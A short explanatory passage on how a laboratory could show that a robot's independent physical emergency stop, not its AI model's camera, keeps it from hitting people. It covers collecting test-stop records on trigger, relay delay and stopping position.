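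A physical safeguard can change which evidence the laboratory needs. If a separate controller stops the robot whenever someone comes too close, and does not use the AI model's camera, the claim that the robot will not hit people can depend on the scanner, the delay and the brakes instead of on how well the model recognises people. Singh and colleagues want a record of what triggered each test stop, how long the relay took to respond and where the robot stopped under load. The laboratory could collect 300 such records in a few days, using a dummy on a trolley and the heaviest load the robot will carry. If every stop worked, and staff had varied the direction, speed and lighting enough, the laboratory could reasonably claim that the stop fails in fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary encounters.
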